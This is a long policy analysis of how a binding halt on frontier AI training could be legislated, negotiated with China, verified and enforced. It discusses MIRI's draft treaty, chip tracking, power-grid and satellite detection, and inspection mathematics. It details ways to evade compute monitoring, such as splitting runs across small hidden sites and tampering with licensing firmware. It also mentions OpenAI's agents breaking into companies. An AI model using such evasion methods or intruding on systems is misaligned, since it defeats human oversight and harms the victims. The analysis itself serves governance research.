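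Even if a governor doesn't veto a state AI bill, the federal government may still block it. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also override these laws, but it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Leading the Future's spending since then suggests that the industry still thinks state policy is worth trying to influence.

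### What a binding halt would still need

The ordinary route to a federal halt has six steps, and someone can block each of them.

| Step | Who can block it |
|---|---|
| A bill that limits training, and not only release | Committee chairs, and sponsors who prefer testing and reporting |
| A vote in both houses | From January, the Democratic leaders |
| An end to debate in the Senate | Any 41 senators |
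| The president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto | Trump, with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives |
| An agency that can find and stop forbidden training | Congress, by withholding money, or the president, through appointments |
| Survival in court | Companies that sue, and judges who agree with them |

The midterms made the second step much easier and the third somewhat easier, but hardly changed the fourth. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and he needs only about a third of either house to sustain a veto. The Democrats could perhaps include a heavy tax on training compute in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but he could veto that as well.

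The first step, preparing a bill that would create a pause, gets less attention than it should. None of the bills with real support in Congress would do this, so even a president who wanted a pause could not sign one today. Campaigners do not need Trump's permission to write a better bill, find a Republican co-sponsor and work out which agency would enforce it. That would be a modest achievement, but it would determine what Congress has ready if a crisis changes how members vote.

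Trump could also skip most of the steps in the table by stretching export controls further, or by claiming emergency powers and ordering companies to stop training. Companies would sue, and they would have a strong precedent in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A company might still obey for a few weeks while the case went on, as Anthropic did in June, though that dispute concerned two models and not its whole business.

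The fifth step takes time no matter who is in charge. An agency would have to get access to companies' records, learn to recognise evasion, and hire people who understand training runs, competing for them with companies that pay far more. SB 27 allows eighteen months between the start of its cap and the first compulsory independent checks, and a federal agency starting from nothing would probably not be much quicker.

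## An agreement between the United States and China

Even if Congress stopped every frontier AI company in America, Chinese companies could carry on. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) examines a passage of the September essay in which Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more than that, China could pull ahead.

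### How long the United States could stop alone

MIRI estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its draft treaty of November 2025, that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no others did, the next closest developer would take longer to catch up, probably a couple of years. MIRI adds that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence, so a country that catches up has not necessarily built anything catastrophic.

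In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if democracies had a two-year lead, they could spend six months of it on safety. The same share of a six-month lead would be about six weeks, which is also the minimum length of Anthropic's current delay.

Measuring a lead in months also leaves out what the leader can do with it. Bauschard points out that one country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI in its factories, and that a new release can reverse the order within weeks. A Chinese model that could break into American power stations faster than anyone could defend them would matter far more than one that moved up one place in a ranking.

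The American lead in hardware is much larger. The Decoder describes an analysis, cited by Anthropic, that puts the total computing capacity of the Chinese chip designer Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools that make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, an essay from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, is more skeptical of controls on these exports, noting that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone within a year of Washington tightening them. But a country that can make good phone chips may still be far from making enough AI chips to train many frontier models.

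Anthropic says Chinese companies stay close with so much less hardware because they use smuggled chips, rent computing power in foreign data centres, and distil American models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation for the rapidly closing gap and wanted tighter export controls. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), three American security agencies made a similar accusation in September against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three others. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its account suits its interests. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official says Washington sees distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers call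 it one factor among several.

The effect of a pause depends partly on whether Chinese companies mostly copy American models through distillation or rely on their own research. If American companies stopped training but kept selling their existing models, Chinese companies that depended on copying would catch up with those models and then slow down, since they would have nothing better to copy. Companies that relied mainly on their own research would overtake the American models. So people who think China mostly copies should worry less about an American halt than they usually do.

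Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the American position harder to maintain. The best ones are Chinese, and American businesses already use them. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb and DoorDash among them, and reports that two Republican committee chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. During a halt, customers who wanted something better than the last American model could download a newer Chinese one. Developers in other countries could also build on that model, so a deal between only the United States and China could not last as long.

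PauseAI thinks a ban in the United States would be enough at first, and one of its arguments does not depend entirely on how far behind China is. Once a government recognises that uncontrollable AI threatens its own people, it has a security reason to stop other countries from building it too. An American ban might therefore lead the United States to press hard for a global one. That is plausible, but if the American lead is six months, the United States would have to persuade China within six months. PauseAI writes that nobody should worry if China joins a treaty "somewhat later", which is true only if the delay is fairly short.

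### A race or a coordination problem

In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic described the rivalry as a race and argued that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI because the leaders can shape the rules for everyone else. Amodei gave a more alarming reason in his September essay, quoted by Bauschard: Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies avoid and, if they survived, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

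This view assumes that the winner of the race keeps control of its AI, and that a lead in models turns into lasting military power. Bauschard thinks the first assumption contradicts the rest of Amodei's essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control. A Chinese government that expected to lose a decisive race might also attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before it lost, so a bigger American lead could make the United States less safe.

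On the other view, both governments would rather hold back together than race, and race only because neither can be sure the other would hold back. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is closer to this view, and argues that winner-takes-all thinking has taken hold in Washington and makes a conflict with China more likely. The main assumptions are that both leaderships see uncontrolled AI as a threat to themselves and that they could reassure each other.

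Two governments with the same interests could be in either situation, depending on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose each government values winning the race at 10, mutual restraint at 6, losing to its rival at −5, and a loss of control of AI, which would harm both countries, at −30. Let d be the chance that a race ends in loss of control, whether one country races or both do. Racing alone is then worth 10(1 − d) − 30d, or 10 − 40d, which is better than mutual restraint only if d is below 10%. If both race and nobody loses control, assume that each has an even chance of winning.

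| Chance that racing ends in loss of control | The government's best choice |
|---|---|
| 5% | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 15% | Hold back if at least 76% sure that the rival will |
| 20% | Hold back if at least 60% sure |
| 50% | Hold back if at least 19% sure |

The values are invented, but many other values produce the same pattern. Better inspections make a government more confident that its rival is complying, which helps at 15% or 20% but not at 5%. Evidence that AI is dangerous can turn a race into a coordination problem, and further evidence then lowers the trust a deal requires. But there will be no agreement if either government sees little danger, however frightened the other is.

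Nobody can tell from speeches whether a government wants mutual restraint or wants to win, since one that intends to win can still call for safe AI. Actions that give up an advantage are better evidence. China might stop one of its companies from training a stronger model when nobody had asked it to, or admit foreign inspectors to a data centre. The United States might offer to sell more chips in return for inspections. Negotiators could also learn from how each side responds to a workable inspection scheme. A government that wants mutual restraint should become more willing to sign, while one that wants to win will probably find a new objection.

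On this evidence, the American government is currently in a race. Trump's dismissal of an AI takeover puts him near the top of the table. China is harder to place. Amodei expects the Communist Party to slow China's companies a little for its own sake, but China has not yet offered the kind of sacrifice that would settle where it belongs.

China could also want mutual restraint but reject a particular version of it. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If each country stopped where it is, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the pause lasted. A common limit low enough to bind both countries, like MIRI's, would require the United States to give up that lead. Even if both governments preferred some kind of pause to a race, they could easily spend six months arguing about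 which kind to adopt.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The coalition MIRI proposes would start with the United States and China, the first members of an Executive Council that would govern the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the limits and inspections. The council could add other powerful states later, but MIRI wants to keep it small so that the rules can be changed quickly. Every other country could join the coalition without a seat on the council, and MIRI expects most to do so once they understand the risks. The coalition would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, and would impose economic sanctions on those that still refused to join.

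The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and ordinary businesses as well as frontier companies. The ban on training above 10^24 operations would affect both countries. It would prohibit repeating the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

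MIRI proposes to answer violations with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans, and to "disrupt" a project to build superintelligence if nothing else worked. These threats might well deter a small country, but they are much less convincing against the founding members, the United States and China, because sanctions between them would hurt both, and an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. A council of two also cannot outvote a member that cheats. In practice, each founder's main protection would be the threat to resume training, which deters a government that fears a race but not one that expects to win it.

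A country could also leave openly. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, but that is half the lead that MIRI thought the United States had. The departing country would already have gathered its AI chips into a few large facilities, and it could start using them as soon as the inspectors left. If inspections continued throughout, a longer notice period would give the other members time to change the government's mind or to prepare. A determined superpower could ignore the notice period, but doing so would reveal its intentions.

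MIRI acknowledges that the treaty would give up the benefits of more capable AI for potentially decades, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. It accepts these harms and risks because it considers even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. In November 2025, MIRI also acknowledged that there was no political will for the treaty. It believed then that the terms were technically sufficient, but warned that advances in AI could weaken them. AI has advanced rapidly in the year since.

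### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

Lifland and the AI Futures Project would accept MIRI's treaty, which they call Plan S, or their own Plan A. Unlike most advocates of a treaty, they want the United States to pause AI research before China has agreed to anything. If talks with China failed, American companies would slowly resume research under Plan B, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

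By pausing first, the United States would make a sacrifice that shows its willingness to stop in a way statements cannot. If Chinese leaders are holding back from a deal only because they don't believe Americans would ever stop, the pause should change their minds. If they want to win, they can negotiate for six months without intending to agree while Chinese companies catch up. A deadline would limit the damage, but if the United States announced one, China would know exactly how long to stall.

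The plan therefore uses up the American lead to find out what China wants. If the lead is six months and the talks break down after four, the United States resumes development with about two months left, a third of the lead Plan B would otherwise have had. Lifland accepts this risk because, if safety takes many years, the lead was never going to be enough, and the United States loses little by using it to seek a deal.

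A pause that bound China would address Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but not his other two reasons against pausing, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Amodei nevertheless said in December that the world should accept a global pause, so his worry about China is probably his main objection to pausing.

In the third step of the September plan, Amodei wants the United States to pursue cooperation with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He hopes for an extra year or two to make AI safe, which is two to four times MIRI's estimate of the US lead. Without Chinese cooperation, the United States could take that long only by extending its lead, and restricting China's chips through export controls is the most obvious way to do that.

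The same controls make cooperation harder. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The essay had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. His description of the plan is accurate, though the plan may still be sensible.

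Salib and Goldstein want the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress unless it accepts a deal that slows both countries. This threat gives China a reason to sign only if the United States would lift its controls afterwards, though controls that stay in place whatever China does can still gain time. But the United States could not take back chips already sold. If China accepted a deal, bought a million chips and then withdrew, the United States would have given up its best means of surviving a failed pause. Releasing the chips in stages, and only into monitored facilities, would reduce that risk.

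### What governments have said and done

Governments made many statements about AI in the last third of 2026, but hardly any concerned a halt. A useful test is whether a proposal would prevent a company from training a more capable model. A government can sincerely support safety standards, hotlines and human control without proposing anything that meets this test.

*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) lists what leaders said about AI after the UN General Assembly opened in the third week of September. On Monday 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", the closest any listed official came to asking for less AI progress. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was among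 those OpenAI's agents had broken into, asked the Security Council for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the mood but wanted every country to halt the most dangerous work, particularly recursive self-improvement, which none of the listed leaders had asked for.

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington the same Wednesday for a three-day state visit. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged both sides to discuss pacing in their AI dialogue that month, starting with a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. The two governments agreed to narrower measures. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they will establish a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military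 crisis communications. The White House said the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but this does not oblige either country to build less of it.

The Chinese government's own account of the visit lists eight "deliverables and understandings". The first, as carried by People's Daily in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is a relationship of "strategic stability on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". A pause that froze China in second place would be hard to describe as reciprocal. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Chinese state media confirmed the hotline and that Xi said AI must develop under human control.

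The hotline fails the test, but it is still an agreement between the two governments that matter most. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, it was much easier to reach than a pause would be because each side benefits from being able to call the other in a crisis, even if it trusts the other very little. A country that pauses, however, gives something up immediately and has to hope that its rival does too. If an AI system escapes and starts attacking networks in both countries, officials will at least have an agreed way to discuss it. Successful calls might build some trust, although according to the institute's essay, they would make the race less reckless without ending it.

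On 8 December, reporters asked China's foreign ministry about Amodei's remark that the world should accept a global pause. The News International quotes the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, as saying that governments must "accurately gauge the appropriate level of regulation" and promptly improve measures to keep AI from getting out of control. She called for a global governance framework "based on broad consensus", and the ministry asked for "genuine multilateralism". This response was friendlier than the commerce ministry's in September, perhaps because the question was about a global pause rather than withholding chips from China. But Mao neither accepted a pause nor ruled one out, and a government worried about too much regulation could also talk about gauging the appropriate level.

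China's emphasis on multilateralism could cause trouble for a treaty that two countries run through their own council. The Toda Peace Institute's proposal is closer to China's language. It calls for a UN General Assembly process on checking frontier AI and a body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body could in principle impose a halt, but it would need the consent of many more governments, including the US government, which had just rejected any international scheme.

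Britain hopes to begin by getting countries to agree on principles. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue while it chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China are both G20 members, so both could join the compact without either having to join a project led by the other.

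None of those four subjects requires a halt, though a strict reading of human oversight might rule out AI that develops its successors on its own. To turn the compact into a conditional pause, its members would have to agree on what counts as losing control and promise to stop training before reaching it. Burnham's timing is also awkward because, if MIRI's estimate still holds, an American halt that began today would use up the whole lead by June, about halfway through Britain's year in the chair.

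## Detecting and stopping forbidden training

If the United States and China agreed to a halt, each would need a way to tell whether the other was complying and a way to respond if it wasn't. Inspectors would have to count the world's AI chips, locate the data centres that hold them, find out what the chips are being used for, and detect a violation early enough for governments to act. They could already do much of this for the largest data centres, but the work gets harder as the forbidden training run gets smaller.

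### How many chips a run needs

An H100, the Nvidia chip that most proposals use as their unit, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, or 40% of its rated maximum. Over 100 days, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would need about 290.

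Newer chips bring these numbers down. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, counts a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips as about 18 H100s, and estimates how much electricity both kinds use, including cooling. On those figures, runs of 100 days would need:

| Operations | H100s | Power | B200s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 47 MW | 13,000 | 29 MW |
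| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4.7 MW | 1,300 | 2.9 MW |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.47 MW | 130 | 0.29 MW |

The smallest run would fit on about 16 B200 servers and use as much electricity as 240 American households. Less precise arithmetic would roughly halve all these numbers. A developer who trains for longer also needs fewer chips at once. Over a year, the run of 10^26 operations takes about 3,500 B200s and 8 MW. As training methods improve, the same capability takes fewer operations.

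### Counting the chips

New AI chips are relatively easy to track because so few factories can make them. Under Article VI of MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Manufacturers already keep sales records, but nobody yet runs such a tracking system. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and expect tracking would work today. If it failed, governments could still halt production at the handful of factories involved.

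Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Less than 3% of those would be enough for the run of 10^26 operations. MIRI estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s to China, so some of the unaccounted-for chips are probably there.

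Article V of the draft treaty gives each country 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, with its location and, where possible, the chips' serial numbers. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so nobody could report chips as scrap and then secretly repair them. Governments might also offer to buy chips from small owners.

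A hidden stock of chips is less of a problem if tracking new chips works. Inspectors would then have to find the old chips only once, and the stock would shrink as its chips wore out. But AI chips usually last a few years, which is long enough for several training runs.

### Locating the data centres

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can already reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every one above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

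Most of the runs in the table fall below that line. The run of 10^26 operations is well above it if the developer finishes in 100 days, but not if the developer uses B200s and takes a year. These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the training. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could not completely rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger sites in that range would be difficult to conceal. Their 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

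Electricity records could reveal smaller sites. Utilities already use them to look for cannabis farms and cryptocurrency miners. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, and Parshall calculates that even 16 H100 chips would draw about 26 kW, day and night. British Columbia's utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power it billed for, and cut theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that the stolen power went to sites about as large as a 16-chip cluster.

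A more careful cheat would hide the chips inside a business that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall counts about 235,000 places in the United States that could hide 16 H100s, and calculates how many random inspections it would take to find one that does. If a run uses n hidden sites and inspectors visit a fraction f of the possible ones, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. In Parshall's main estimate, a run of 10^26 operations over two years needs 131 sites, and inspectors have a 95% chance of finding one if they visit 2.3% of the possible places, or about 2,650 a year. A run of 10^25 needs only 13 sites, so inspectors have to visit about 24,000 places a year for the same chance. Under less favourable assumptions about where the chips are, the two runs require about 6,700 and 40,000 inspections a year. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out about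 30,000 a year.

A developer who splits a large run across many sites may escape satellite detection, but gives inspectors more chances to find part of it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that split training can evade limits on cluster size, though its cost rises steeply with scale, and that chip registers, whistleblowers and inspections restore much of the oversight. Small runs remain a problem. By Parshall's formula, a run of 10^24 operations needs only one or two sites, so inspectors would have to visit roughly 100,000 places a year to catch it. Random visits therefore cannot enforce the draft treaty's limit against a developer willing to wait two years.

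Parshall also assumes that the inspectors can trust the electricity records, and leaves out sites that generate their own power. Those assumptions suit an American government looking for a rogue American company, but not one looking for a secret Chinese project, because China would control the records.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still have to distinguish forbidden training from other uses of AI chips. The simplest method is to put people inside, like the evaluators Anthropic has let in, but working for governments. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but that inspections can often take their place. Article VII of the draft treaty relies on this, allowing inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of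 power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared jobs to check that the results match. If none of these shows what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.

Companies that rent out computing power already keep records of who used which chips and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they add up each customer's operations, using much the same formula as in the example above, and report the totals to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year. These reports would help catch a customer who lied about a past run, but they would be too infrequent to stop a run in progress, since a 100-day run could start and finish between two reports.

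Automatic monitoring is at the prototype stage. Training repeats a cycle of calculations, which gives a data centre's power use a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to detect this rhythm with a meter, but tested it on synthetic data because companies do not share real measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that programs using several kinds of data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy on a test dataset. It warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

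When violations are rare, a program that is 95% accurate will flag more permitted jobs than forbidden ones. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 jobs, of which ten are forbidden, and the program is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flag about 50 others. Inspectors can look more closely at all 60, but a government could not reasonably impose sanctions based on one alarm.

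Each country also has to trust the monitoring equipment. American officials would doubt a Chinese device that reported no violations, and Chinese officials would worry that an American one was copying their models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything entering or leaving a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Someone would still have to work out from the record whether the activity was allowed.

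### The compute pause button

The most ambitious proposals would build the limit into the chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", which would combine hardware controls with tracking of chips and customers, and with legal powers such as export controls and production quotas. One member of the team works for PauseAI.

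The part most like a button is offline licensing. Each chip would have a budget of operations, and when it had used them up it would stop, or slow down severely, until its owner obtained a new licence from a national or international authority. To pause large training runs, the authority would refuse to renew the licences. The chip would not need an internet connection, because someone could bring the licence on a storage device. Al Ramiah and colleagues collected estimates of how much research this and four other hardware controls still needed:

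| Control | How it would work | Research needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | The chip stops when its licence runs out | Less than a year, if firmware does the counting | Owners could tamper with the firmware or forge licences |
| Fixed sets | Only a limited number of chips can work together | Less than a year | Developers could split training across sets |
| Model locking | The chip encrypts a model so that it runs only where an authority allows | One to five years | The developer could still misuse the model internally |
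| Sealed supervisor | A tamper-proof processor watches everything the chip does | Several years | Nobody has built one ready for use |
| Operation cap | The supervisor stops the chip at a set total | Several years | Developers could divide a run into smaller ones |

The two fastest controls are also the easiest to evade. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* proposes that governments make chip designers adopt licensing firmware, which is software built into the chip. It also proposes that governments find out who owns existing chips, so that they can call the owners and get them to update. But an owner could decline to install the new version. This approach might work on a university, but it would not work on a smuggler or a government that was cheating.

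All these times also count from when serious work starts. MIRI's draft cites a 2024 estimate that chip security good enough to use between rival states would take two to five years to develop. By November 2025 MIRI knew of no significant progress, so it left the estimate unchanged. A government that wants this security working in 2029 should probably have started funding it already.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are fairly optimistic about verification in the long run. Their working paper for the research organisation RAND, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describes six separate ways to check large-scale use of AI chips, each of which might be enough on its own once fully developed. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. They expect that cheats could get round all three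 until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which governments could use with little preparation.

### Further training and ordinary use

Even a perfect limit on new models would do little about a dangerous model that already exists, so authorities would have to control how people use it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that authorities may need to restrict training, further training and use separately.

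The draft treaty limits further training to 10^23 operations. About 29 H100s, or two B200 servers, could complete a run of that size in 100 days. Inspectors could see such a run in a declared data centre, but elsewhere it would be close to undetectable except through the people involved.

Research by AI models may be harder still to police, because from outside it looks like ordinary use. A chip does the same kind of work whether it is helping a customer write accounting software or helping an engineer design a better training method. MIRI wrote that it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing forbidden research. It was not very worried about this in August 2025, when models did not seem capable enough for their research to matter much. Models now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so a treaty today would have to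 deal with the harder problem.

Inspectors could read what the models are asked to do, as AI companies already do to look for attempts to make biological weapons. That would let foreign officials see the private business of millions of customers. Inspectors could instead monitor researchers. The draft treaty proposes interviews, checks on where AI researchers work, and auditors inside the riskiest organisations. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so this is possible, but it would require a government to track people because of what they know.

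### Detecting a violation in time

Someone determined enough could probably break any of these rules somewhere. Supporters of an agreement reply that inspectors only have to catch a serious violation early enough for other governments to respond. Their case is stronger because the clusters that are hardest to find are also the slowest. The draft treaty gives the time a cluster of each size would take to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, and a target date for bringing it under monitoring.

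| Size in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except in the first row, the target roughly matches the time the cluster would need. Inspectors have months to find a cluster in a shipping container, but with 100,000 chips they have no time, so they would need to be in the building already and able to cut the power. The reply therefore works well against small secret projects but badly against a country that openly orders its largest data centres to start training. It also assumes that the limit is low enough for a single run just above it to be harmless. If two years of training on 16 chips became enough to make something dangerous, slow clusters would matter as much as fast ones.

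Insiders may be the best source of early warning. Article X of the draft treaty would let them report anonymously, void any contract that required their silence, and offer asylum to them and their families. A secret run needs more people than one might guess from its number of chips. Parshall estimates that 130 small sites would keep at least one or two technicians busy full time, and that electricians, internet providers and building staff might notice something too. But Baker and colleagues warn that nobody knows how well whistleblowing would work, because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Soldiers at a military base who believe they are protecting their country, and would go to prison for talking, may well stay quiet.

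A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can ask it for an explanation. The suspected member must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and explain within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected member must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. The whole process could take about a week, which is fast enough for any training run on fewer than about 1,000 chips.

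The council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Either country could also reject individual inspectors. The draft treaty partly makes up for this by letting each country gather its own intelligence and see everything the inspectors learn. But since the treaty is meant for two governments that do not trust each other, it probably should not let either one block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it.

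A government may have honest reasons to keep inspectors out. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI chips for work it would never show to a rival, and the draft treaty allows lighter inspections at those sites. But those sites are also the obvious places to cheat, and both countries might refuse to sign a rule strict enough to prevent that.

### Responding to a violation

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and don't say what should happen next. If a company breaks the agreement and its government wants to keep it, enforcement is fairly simple, because the police can cut the power, seize the chips and arrest the managers. One reason to gather chips into a few large data centres is that a single switch can then stop thousands of them. The remaining cases are governments that cheat or that protect a company that does.

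Economic sanctions are the usual first step, but they work slowly and sometimes not at all. The United Nations began imposing sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran did not accept the main limits on it until 2015, whereas a training run can finish in 100 days. Sanctions might still deter a government that knows about them in advance and believes that other countries would impose them.

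Denying a country chips targets the offence more directly. PauseAI notes that the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips have remote kill switches, so that in some important ways "the Pause button is already built". Using the switches would stop the production of new chips, including many that have nothing to do with AI, but the chips already in data centres would keep running. The threat of denial also gives a country a reason to build its own chip industry, which inspectors would find harder to track. China has been building one since the United States began restricting its chip supply. The draft treaty tries to prevent members from stockpiling AI chips before leaving by letting its council cap the world's annual production.

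As a last resort, Article XII permits cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not occupy territory or try to change the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. As precedents, MIRI cites the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. It argues that countries would consider such attacks anyway, and that spelling out the rules makes the threat clearer and harder to abuse.

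Military strikes on suspected training sites raise serious objections besides the danger of starting a war with a nuclear power. The draft treaty bases the right to strike on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but many lawyers would deny that a training run is an armed attack. The evidence may also be poor. If inspectors cannot always tell AI training from climate simulation, one country might bomb another's weather service by mistake. A strike may also come too late, because the owner can copy a finished model to another building in minutes, which is impossible with a centrifuge hall. The council is supposed to review each attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on it could presumably veto the finding.

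Weak penalties make it more important to catch cheats. Parshall gives a standard rule: cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). A 95% chance of detection therefore deters anyone whose gain would be less than 19 times the penalty. A 99% chance raises that threshold to 99 times the penalty, and Parshall estimates that it takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections. For a large run in a country that lets inspectors in, hiring more of them would be much easier than making a threat of war believable.

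Keeping inspectors out also suggests that a country has something to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as in nuclear inspections. The other side could then respond without first finding any hidden chips.

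## What earlier restraints on technology show

Rivals have previously had to agree on limits for other technologies, check each other and respond to cheating. PauseAI lists eight international agreements and bodies, including the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and biological weapons, as evidence that a treaty on AI is possible. Sceptics reply that people only give up technologies they don't much want. Five well-known cases give some support to each side.

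### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from a tumour-causing virus. A colleague worried that these genes might get into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg agreed to hold off. In 1973 other researchers gave E. coli a gene for antibiotic resistance, and scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to address the risk.

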